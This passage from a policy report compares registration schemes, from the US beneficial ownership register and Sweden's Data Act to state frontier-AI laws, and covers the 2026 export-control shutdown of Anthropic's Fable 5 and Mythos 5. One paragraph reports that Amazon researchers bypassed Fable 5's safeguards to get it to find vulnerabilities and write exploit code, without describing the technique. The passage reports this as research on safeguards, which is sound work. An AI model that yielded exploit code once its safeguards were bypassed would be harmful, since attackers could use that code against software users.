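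The states seem to have the better legal argument. It would be odd for Congress to put the power to undo most of the Act in a clause for exempting companies whose reports are not useful. If the court agrees, domestic companies could have to report again without a new vote in Congress. Congress could also settle the dispute by amending the Act to match the Treasury's rule, but in *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026), Dickinson Wright thought this unlikely before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

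### Deleting the records

American companies had filed about 15 million reports by the time of the exemption. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that it would delete the information about Americans in these reports. According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, FinCEN will search the database once, using documents such as passports and driving licences to identify Americans, and delete their records without waiting for a request. It will keep any information about Americans that arrives after 10 February 2027.

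Trade associations had asked for the deletion, partly to protect privacy. Their *Joint Trades CTA Letter Jan 2026* (2026) notes that the database holds names, addresses and identity document numbers, which a thief could misuse. The letter also gives a political reason, warning against leaving the data "warehoused" until a new administration changes the policy. Quebec had accused Canada's government of much the same motive.

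Deleting a register makes it more expensive to restore. At FinCEN's average of about $660 per company, having 15 million companies file again would cost them around $10 billion. That is probably too high, because part of the original cost was learning what the law required. The records also lose value even if nobody deletes them, because companies have not had to report changes of owner since March 2025. A future administration that inherited the whole database would still need to ask many of them again. Old entries would still help investigators find out who owned a company at the time of a crime.

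The British and Canadian parliaments passed statutes ordering the records destroyed, which gave officials clear authority. FinCEN decided itself to delete its reports. The states argue that it had no power to do so, should have consulted the public first, and would be breaking federal recordkeeping rules. FinCEN says it will coordinate with the National Archives. The states have asked the court to stop the deletion while their case continues, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that it was unclear whether FinCEN had already started. If FinCEN finishes deleting the reports before the court rules, the states could win back the reporting duty without recovering the reports already filed.

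### How far the comparison with AI holds

These registers covered millions of gun owners, residents and small firms, whereas the Commerce Department expected its AI reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies. Repealing an AI register would therefore spare very few voters any trouble. A party can still promise repeal, as the 2024 Republican platform did with Biden's order on AI, but the promise has to appeal to voters for another reason, such as innovation or free speech.

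Mass refusal weakened the Canadian gun registry, and NO2ID threatened the same in Britain, but it is not a realistic tactic for AI companies because a state can easily find out which large developers have not filed. But one company's refusal would matter much more than one farmer's, because that company might own a large share of the most powerful models.

Cost also counts for less. Registration took time that a small shop could hardly spare, but a large AI developer would barely notice it.

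Deleting the list of names in an AI register would do little lasting damage, because a later government could write to 15 companies and rebuild it within weeks. It would find it harder to recover records of which models each company was training on a certain date, or how well the company was protecting them. Companies would probably ask for deletion to protect trade secrets rather than personal privacy.

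The American method of emptying a register could be applied to an AI register with little change. A statute might let officials exempt classes of developer, or raise the number of training operations at which developers must register. If only a handful of companies are above the threshold, a modest increase could exempt most of them. The European Commission can already change the 10^25-operation threshold for general-purpose models, although the European Parliament or the Council can block the change.

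## Licences and registers for computer files replaced by other duties

Sweden's Data Act of 1973, which required licences for computer files containing personal data, is the closest older parallel to a registration scheme for AI models or computing clusters. The regulator received far more applications than legislators had expected and had to neglect inspections to deal with them. Sweden replaced the licence with a duty to notify in 1998, and the European Union abolished general notification in 2018. Both requirements ended because computers had become so common that almost every organisation had to file, not because a hostile government or a court intervened.

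### Sweden's licence for personal data

The Data Act grew out of a dispute over Sweden's 1970 census. Critics feared that officials could link computer records into a detailed picture of each citizen, as Ilshammar recounts in *When Computers Became Dangerous* (2007). Parliament adopted the Act, the first national law of its kind, in April 1973 with broad agreement. The main disagreements on the committee that drafted it were between public authorities, and private companies took little interest in its work.

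Under the Act, anyone who wanted to keep a computer file about identifiable people needed permission from a new authority, the Data Inspection Board, unless parliament or the government had ordered the file. Applicants described the file and its purpose. The Board refused permission if it had reason to expect an undue intrusion into people's privacy. According to an inquiry published by the Swedish Government (2002), it considered:

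- what kind of data the file would hold, and how much;
- how the applicant would collect the data, and from whom;
- what the people in the file thought of it, or would probably think;
- whether the file included people or details that its purpose did not require.

If the Board approved a file, it set the permitted purpose and could add conditions, for example on security, disclosure or how long the data could be kept. Changing or extending the file required new permission. Offenders risked a fine or prison.

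From the start, the Board used a shorter procedure for routine files. Applicants filled in a special form and accepted standard conditions, and officials did not really examine the application. By the spring of 1979 the Board had received about 20,000 applications and dealt with 18,000 of them, 65% by the shorter procedure, as von Brunken reported in *User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden* (1979). The other 6,300 or so went through the full procedure, and many of them took a lot of work. The Board charged 315 kronor an hour for its time. Research files often needed full examination. The sociologist Carl-Gunnar Janson complained that the Act was already harming social science, and he wanted to exempt files used purely for research.

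### The reform of 1982

A government committee predicted in 1981 that applications would keep rising, and proposed that the Board examine only the files that mattered most for privacy. Parliament agreed, and from July 1982 an organisation needed permission only if its file contained sensitive data, judgements about people, data taken from another file, or data about people other than its members, employees, customers or similar groups.

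For any other file, the organisation notified the Board, paid an annual fee and received a numbered certificate. Swedish law called the certificate a licence, but the Board issued it without examining the notice, so the procedure was registration. The fees funded the Board's work, according to an earlier inquiry by the Swedish Government (1997).

The number of certificates rose from 8,500 in 1983 to more than 38,500 in 1990, or about 24% a year. The Board could cope with that because a certificate took little work. But the reform was meant to reduce applications for permission and increase inspections, and instead applications kept rising and inspections fell.

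The main reason was that more organisations were using computers. Many applications also mixed sensitive and harmless data, which officials found hard to separate. The reform had saved them little time because they had already been approving most of the exempted files quickly.

In November 1988 the Board itself questioned whether it should examine each file in advance. It expected personal computers and terminals to become as ordinary as telephones during the 1990s. It asked for the power to write general rules for a whole sector and exempt files that followed them, which it received in 1995.

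By then another inquiry had recommended abolishing the permission requirement altogether and having organisations notify the Board of sensitive processing instead. A clear majority of the bodies consulted supported a move from permission to supervision. But most of those that commented on notification opposed it, because they feared the notices would take up a lot of time and give inspectors little useful information.

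The Swedish government put off a new law until the EU had settled its own rules. Meanwhile, people had begun to publish web pages that named other people. Jacob Palme (1998), a Swedish computer scientist, argued that full enforcement of the Data Act would make almost the whole Swedish internet illegal. Palme was writing as a campaigner, but the difficulty was real, because the Act had been written for large central computers.

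Sweden replaced the Data Act with the Personal Data Act on 24 October 1998, though the old rules continued to apply to existing processing until the end of September 2001. The flood of applications had left few people defending the licence, but the timing came from the EU's directive, which required Sweden to change its law anyway.

### Notification across the European Union

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required organisations to notify a national authority before they processed personal data by computer. The notice gave:

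- the organisation's name and address;
- the purpose of the processing;
- the kinds of people and data involved;
- who would receive the data, and any planned transfers outside the EU;
- a general description of security measures.

The authority entered all of this except the security measures in a register that anyone could consult. This was registration rather than licensing, because organisations did not usually have to wait for approval. Authorities had to examine processing in advance only if it posed specific risks.

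Governments could exempt low-risk processing, and organisations that appointed an independent data protection officer, from the duty to notify the authority. Sweden allowed both. Under the government's bill for the 1998 Act, the officer kept a list of the information a notice would have contained, and reported the organisation to the authority if it did not correct a suspected breach. An organisation that had not notified the authority also had to give this information to anyone who asked. The government could require three weeks' notice of especially risky processing. Germany also relied heavily on data protection officers, while Britain made most organisations file and pay every year. A company active in several countries therefore had to learn several sets of forms and exemptions.

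The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, ended the general duty to notify. Its recital 89 calls notification an administrative and financial burden that "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". When the European Commission proposed the change in 2012, it estimated that notification cost businesses €130 million a year. It expected the whole reform to save €2.3 billion a year, mostly by replacing different national laws with one.

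The recital's criticism is mild, since it implies that notification helped in some cases. It also cites no evidence about how often authorities used the registers. But the criticism matches what the Swedish bodies had predicted in 1993. A notice described what an organisation planned to do with data, so an inspector could learn little from it about whether the organisation kept to that plan.

### Records, assessments and prior consultation

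The GDPR replaced notification with three duties. One is to keep an internal record of processing and show it to the authority on request. The record contains much the same information as the old notice, so companies still have to write it down, but the authority no longer has to receive and publish it. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt unless their processing is regular, risky or sensitive. Small firms usually run a regular payroll, so the exemption helps few of them. In May 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to organisations with fewer than 750 employees, unless their processing is likely to pose a high risk.

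An organisation must also carry out an impact assessment before starting processing that is likely to pose a high risk. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures to reduce them. If it shows the risk would remain high despite those measures, the organisation must consult the authority before starting. The authority has eight weeks to give advice, or up to fourteen in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing.

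The new duties focus on risky processing, but they do not necessarily cost less. The Commission's impact assessment for the GDPR estimated that a large data protection assessment would cost €149,000. At that price, the €130 million a year saved on notification would pay for fewer than 900 of them.

Outsiders also can no longer look up in a public register what an organisation does with personal data. And since the organisation assesses its own risk, the authority may never hear about a project that it has wrongly judged safe. (EU legislators later kept a register of exempted AI systems partly to avoid this problem.) The GDPR relies instead on fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking any of these three duties.

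### Britain's fee and register

Britain still has a register, but it is now used mainly to collect money. In February 1982 the home secretary, William Whitelaw, told Parliament that a public register would be the basis of Britain's data protection law, according to Hansard (1982), the parliamentary record. Parliament created the register in 1984, and organisations paid to be on it. The GDPR would have ended the fees that funded the regulator's data protection work, so Britain introduced a separate annual charge.

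Most organisations that process personal data by computer must pay a charge. Since February 2025 it has been £52, £78 or £3,763, depending mainly on the organisation's size. The regulator publishes the names and addresses of those that have paid, but the entries no longer describe what data an organisation holds or why.

The British register has more than a million entries, many times the number Sweden's Board handled. The regulator can manage it because officials don't have to judge each entry. New York's register of AI developers also helps the state collect a fee.

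### Would a fixed threshold of 10^26 go the same way?

Sweden's Data Act had no numerical threshold, but it applied to personal data on a computer, and in 1973 few organisations had one. As computers became cheaper, the same wording covered more and more organisations. A threshold of 10^26 training operations similarly covers only the few companies that can afford that much computing at first.

The first known model above that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also projected how many notable models would have passed the threshold by later dates. Its low and high scenarios assume different levels of investment and numbers of developers near the frontier.

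| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| High | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario the total doubles roughly every year, much faster than Sweden's registrations grew in the 1980s. The figures for 2030 may also be too low. Epoch AI counts only notable models, and it warns that such counts miss many models trained with a thousandth or less of the computation used at the frontier. If the largest training runs continue to double every six months from Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, the largest in early 2030 will use almost 5,000 times the threshold of 10^26, so the count could miss models just above the threshold. Epoch AI also counts models built on the same training run only once, whereas a regulator might require a filing for each version.

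Epoch AI concludes that the threshold could become difficult to use within a few years, though this depends on what the authority does with each filing. Registration alone would be easy to manage. The median projection implies about 70 new models a year between 2027 and 2030, while Sweden's Board handled more than 3,000 applications a year in the 1970s.

Licensing would be much harder. If testing each model took ten specialists three months, the authority would need about 170 of them full time. It might then repeat Sweden's mistake and spend so long on new applications that it neglected models already in use.

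A growing number of developers would also make a register harder to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical way to verify them. Officials can easily name the few companies likely to pass 10^26 operations today, but they would be less likely to notice a missing filing if there were a hundred such companies.

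A revenue test considerably reduces the number of companies covered. California's legislators added one to SB 53, set at $100 million a year, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They later raised it to $500 million, the figure New York also uses. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. That estimate is plausible, but Brookings also says that no existing model came near 10^26 operations, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.

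New York also requires only one statement per developer for its register, however many models the developer trains. If the same eight companies trained all 235 models in the median projection, the state would have only eight registrants. Duties without a revenue test, such as the short report New York and California require on each new frontier model, would grow with the number of models.

The revenue test will not keep the number of registrants low indefinitely if training becomes cheap. At the prices used earlier for New York's law, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. If that cost halved every two years, it would be less than $5 million after ten years. Thousands of companies have revenue above $500 million, and many banks, carmakers and retailers could then afford such a run. Most would probably buy or adapt an existing model instead, but any that trained its own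 might have to register, even if the model was unremarkable by then.

Legislators can avoid this by raising the threshold as technology changes, or by letting an agency do it. California's legislators kept the decision for themselves. They removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust the definitions by regulation, according to a later California Assembly analysis. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, according to National Law Review. Sweden's Data Inspection Board also had to ask for the power to exempt routine files, and waited six years to get it.

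## What takes the place of a halted scheme

The federal government revoked its reporting duty for AI developers in January 2025, but by the end of 2026 developers faced more official scrutiny. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the most advanced models. The Trump administration had arranged to examine models confidentially before release, and had used export controls to force two models off the market. Developers were also giving the government access to models that no law required them to share.

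### What the states took over

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These laws came after the federal duty ended, but the revocation was not their only cause. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, while the federal survey was still in force, and Alex Bores wrote New York's bill in response to what he saw as broken safety commitments. The revocation probably helped sponsors because opponents could no longer argue that developers already reported to the federal government.

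State laws replaced only part of the reporting that the federal government had sought. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to know about training runs months ahead and to know where the largest computing clusters were. California and New York mainly learn how developers say they manage risk and which serious incidents have occurred. Neither state's law requires cluster owners to report their clusters, so a data-centre company that trains no models has nothing to file.

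A state law can also fail to replace a federal one if it uses the federal definitions. New York's LLC Transparency Act, in force since 1 January 2026, was meant to make limited liability companies disclose their owners to the state. It uses the federal Corporate Transparency Act's definition of a reporting company, so when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, the exemption carried over into New York's law. Legislators passed a bill to give the state its own definition, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. The law now covers only companies formed abroad that have registered to do business in New York, a small fraction of those it was meant to cover. If a court overturned the Treasury's exemption, the state law could expand again without a vote by the state legislature.

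The RAISE Act contains its own definition of a frontier model, so a federal agency cannot shrink New York's AI register by changing a federal rule.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Officials who had opposed regulating AI now had a security reason to look at models before release. President Trump called off the first planned signing of an executive order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

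The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

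- ask the government whether a model in development was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Many reports wrongly said the 30 days came before public release.

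The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause only prevents officials from using that section as a source of licensing power. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days later.

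### How Commerce took two models off the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. This one required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model anywhere in the world. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched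 both models off for everyone, including Americans, whose use the letter did not forbid.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

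In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that recalling a product over such a narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the capability was not unusual. An unnamed White House official gave Politico a different account, calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

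The public evidence about the technique favours Anthropic, though the company had an obvious interest in the result and outsiders can't tell what else the government knew. The government also had a reasonable case for acting first. If the bypass had unlocked most of Mythos's abilities, a delay of a few days could have let attackers do damage that no later order would undo.

The legal basis was weaker than the security argument. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions cited in the letter. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source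 code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence worldwide.

The administration ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a published rule on model weights, and then claimed a wider power over models in a private letter.

### Who challenged the letter, and why Commerce lifted it

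Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate it (The Next Web, 2026). Legion is a legal technology company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws.

Commerce began easing the controls three days later, with a second letter on 26 June that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign staff work on it. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Legion then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge had decided whether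 the first letter was lawful.

There are two partial explanations for the reversal. Anthropic's, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is technical. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says this blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick emphasised promises in his letter lifting the controls. According to the Atlantic Council, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and that Mythos 5 would stay restricted to approved American organisations.

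Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Legion's lawsuit may have added some pressure, but nothing published shows that it did. The next developer can protect itself by fixing a reported flaw if the classifier was decisive, but it may have to cooperate on releases that have no known flaw if the promises were.

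BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told members of Congress at a July hearing that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He said Commerce had evaluated the risk itself, and that such assessments were the job of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what assessment supported the original order.

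### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed its controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of making the general release it had planned. OpenAI said it had changed the launch at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given a "green light" for wider release, and GPT-5.6 went on general release the next day.

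Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) and, at greater length, in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government's steps together let officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it, though no single step created a licensing system. Critics on the right had reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as a de facto involuntary preapproval regime, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

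"Licensing" was the correct word for Anthropic's two models between 12 and 30 June, because the company needed a licence to serve foreign users. Whether the word fits GPT-5.6 is less clear. No known order required OpenAI to wait, and in theory it could have refused, but Commerce had just shut down a competitor's main product. Kessler later made the connection when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

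"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description only for the few American companies that sell the most capable closed models. The framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and nobody expects it to bind Chinese developers.

| | Biden's reporting duty | California and New York | Federal arrangement of 2026 |
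|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 training operations, or a large cluster | 10^26 training operations, with a revenue test for the heavier duties | Classified test of cyber capability |
| What officials receive | Plans, security measures and test results | Safety frameworks and incident reports; in New York, a registration statement | Access to the model itself |
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes | Not on paper |
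| Can officials stop a release? | No | Not because a model is dangerous | Not under the June order, but Commerce has used export controls |

The comparison is awkward for those who welcomed the January 2025 revocation as an end to government interference. But continuing to require the reports would probably not have prevented the events of 2026. Mythos's capabilities alarmed officials, and an administration that already had Anthropic's test results might have intervened just as forcefully, or sooner.

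### A framework that nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August. Three days later they briefed a handful of technology companies and told them it would stay confidential. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the government would keep models in high-security environments, log everyone who used them and involve officials from several agencies in each review. It is unclear whether models pass or fail these reviews and, if they do, by what standard. OpenAI said in September that it had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive, but neither companies nor officials have to disclose that a review took place.

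The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight, which products companies may release and which customers may have them. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government agreed terms with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents.

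The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full:

- the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of the June order, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

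The messages start on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were evidently approving customer lists before they had finished writing down how the system would work.

### Why secret criteria are harder to contest

Before the compliance deadline, a company that objected to the AI Diffusion Rule could read it, work out what it would cost and compare each clause with the underlying statute.

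The 2026 arrangement is much harder for a developer to challenge. A developer can't show that officials misapplied a standard if it hasn't seen the standard, or that they treated a competitor more gently if the competitor's review is secret. It may not even have a decision to challenge, because if officials ask for a delay and the company agrees, the government can say that the company acted voluntarily. The June order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

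Customers and smaller developers affected by a private settlement know even less, and they may run out of time to get a ruling. Legion's case ended when the shutdown did. Just Security, a legal journal, had predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without plausible statutory backing. A judge may rule that way, but only in a live dispute, and Commerce can end the dispute by lifting the restriction. A company that depends on the same officials for its next release also has a strong reason to settle.

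In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that Congress also needs to see the White House's AI framework to write its own rules, and that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some firms left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining.

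### The security case for secrecy

The government says disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It also relies on a 2015 law that protects shared cybersecurity information, and says the names of trusted partners come from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence.

Some of the arguments for secrecy are persuasive. A published set of test tasks would soon lose its value, because developers could train on it. Attackers could also learn from it which abilities the government fears most and which it has not thought to test. Foreign intelligence services could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to decide where to try to steal it. Companies might share less about unreleased models if a competitor could request the file.

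These reasons apply much less to procedural rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some test details should be classified, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. Publishing the criteria is riskier than this suggests, since an exact capability threshold might help a developer stay just below it. But an attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can appeal.

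The government's position on whether the framework is classified has also shifted. The June order classified the test and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted. When critics raised this, a White House spokesperson said, "just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. By the end of October, officials were withholding the framework under the exemption for classified information. No court appears to have ruled on whether they may do so.

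### What voluntary disclosure can cover

Voluntary testing predates the June order. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, access to major new models before and after release. These agreements outlived Biden's order, so the federal government kept some access to the leading models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for informing the public of the results.

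CAISI published some assessments of its own, but in June 2026 administration officials told it to stop while they carried out the new order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had already made it remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The public was learning less about AI models even though the government was gaining access to more of them.

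After the shutdown, Anthropic promised much more than Biden's survey had asked for. It said it would give officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards. It would also tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of those safeguards, and supply staff and computing power for government testing. Anthropic said such rules should become binding regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The promises cover only Anthropic, and no published law penalises the company for dropping them.

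The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. A compulsory register makes the first of these gaps easier to detect, even when the form asks for very little, because officials can see that a known developer has failed to file. A company that submits nothing under the voluntary framework may have no covered model, or may have one and prefer not to share it.

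## How easy it should be to stop a registration scheme

Supporters of government oversight of AI development usually want the rules to outlast the government that made them, while critics want to be able to remove rules that turn out to be a mistake. Older American programmes have been less permanent than either side tends to assume. In each of their first ten years, they had a 4 to 5% chance of ending or changing form. Polls in 2026 show that most Americans want stricter AI rules, but the pollsters asked about safety testing and the pace of development, not registration.

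### Why supporters want a scheme to last

AI may become dangerous only after years in which a register seems pointless. Hadfield and colleagues expected large models to become "systemically important", a term financial regulators use for banks whose failure would damage the whole economy. They admitted that nobody yet knew what the models could do, and wanted a register so that governments could act if such effects appeared. A legislature that closes the register before then loses that option. It may also lose track of models released while the register is closed. McKernon and colleagues would have developers file before public release, so a register reopened on those terms might not cover models already on the market.

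If risks appear after a scheme has stopped, a government can restart it, provided it has kept the legal power to do so. Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, and the mandatory survey of developers began 88 days later. That is fast for a government but slow compared with AI training. In 88 days, a cluster at the order's reporting threshold, running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, could complete about three training runs of 10^26 operations. The possibility of late risks is therefore a good reason to protect the legal power and the old records, but a weaker reason to make companies keep filing without a break.

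Supporters also worry about who will defend a register. A few wealthy companies bear the cost and can pay lobbyists to fight it. Everyone else gains only a slightly lower chance of a disaster, so few people will ask their representatives to keep it. The $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores fits this pattern. But by then, groups favouring regulation had outspent their opponents nationwide, which suggests that the public side is less defenceless than supporters fear. However, some of Bores's support came from groups linked to Anthropic, which could withdraw its money if its interests changed.

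A registration duty also works badly if everyone expects it to end. A developer that expects the law to be repealed after the next election may have an employee estimate its training operations by hand instead of building a reliable system to count them across its data centres. Critics can then cite the poor filings as proof that the register is useless. But the same argument would justify making any rule hard to repeal, including a bad one. A company that has spent heavily on complying may even defend a bad rule, because new competitors would have to spend the same.

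### Why critics want a way out

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made an influential case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the proposals in *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a pen or a computer. He concluded that a regulator that insists on safety would have to limit most people to a restricted service instead of the full model. The few companies with full access could use their models to build better ones, and a licensing board would decide who could join them. Howard expected that the companies would capture the board and that people without access would steal the models.

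Howard warned that the effects "may turn out to be impossible to undo". An easy repeal would not solve this problem, because a company that built up a lead under the licensing system would keep it afterwards. If he is right, legislators need to be careful before they adopt licensing, and a clause that ends it after five years offers little protection.

It is hard to say how much of the concentration a licence would cause, because Howard also describes other forces that favour large companies, such as Google's data and in-house chips. His objection applies much less to registration, because nobody on a registration board can keep a newcomer out. Howard himself would require disclosure from anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure and, in certain cases, safety checks and audits beforehand.

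Critics of registration therefore rely heavily on predicting that it will grow into licensing. Its supporters have given them some reason to think so, but growth is not automatic. Medicare's sponsors hoped that public health insurance for the elderly would lead to coverage for other groups. Patashnik and Zelizer note that this did not happen, although Medicare was a great political success. Sweden replaced licences for computer files with simple notification. Neither example is much of a guide to an office like New York's, which can add questions to its form without a vote. Critics could address that power more directly by limiting it than by making the whole register easy to repeal.

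The danger of a leak depends on what the register holds. Hadfield and colleagues wanted developers to report their training methods, training data and models' known capabilities to one highly secure office, so a thief who got in would learn about every leading developer at once. New York's short form avoids most of this risk, but the state also loses less if its register closes, since officials could find much of the information elsewhere.

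Civil liberties arguments concern what officials might do with a scheme that works. In a 2026 essay on the government's treatment of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concluded that "the government actually has way more leverage over private companies than we realized". One of his examples was federal control over permits for new power generation, which data centres need. A vindictive official could use a register of computing clusters to find where to apply that pressure.

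Howard also feared surveillance of ordinary people. He argued that volunteers could train a large model together on gaming computers, so a government serious about enforcing limits would have to monitor personal machines. A million gaming cards that each contributed 10^13 useful operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days. Organising that many volunteers would be very difficult. Officials who only want a list of the main developers can accept that they might miss such a project, but officials who run a licensing system would find it harder to ignore.

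The reply to Patel is that companies gain little protection from not having a register, since the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market without one. A statute that limits what officials may do with filings would protect companies more, as long as the president could not cancel it alone, because making a scheme easy to stop also makes its safeguards easy to remove.

How hard it should be to stop a scheme depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If New York kept a useless register for another five years, a handful of rich companies would waste some money on forms and fees. A useless licensing system could delay valuable products for everyone and keep competitors out permanently. Supporters therefore have their strongest case for making a scheme hard to stop when it requires only a short form, while critics have their strongest case for an easy exit when officials can refuse permission.

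### What research on termination has found

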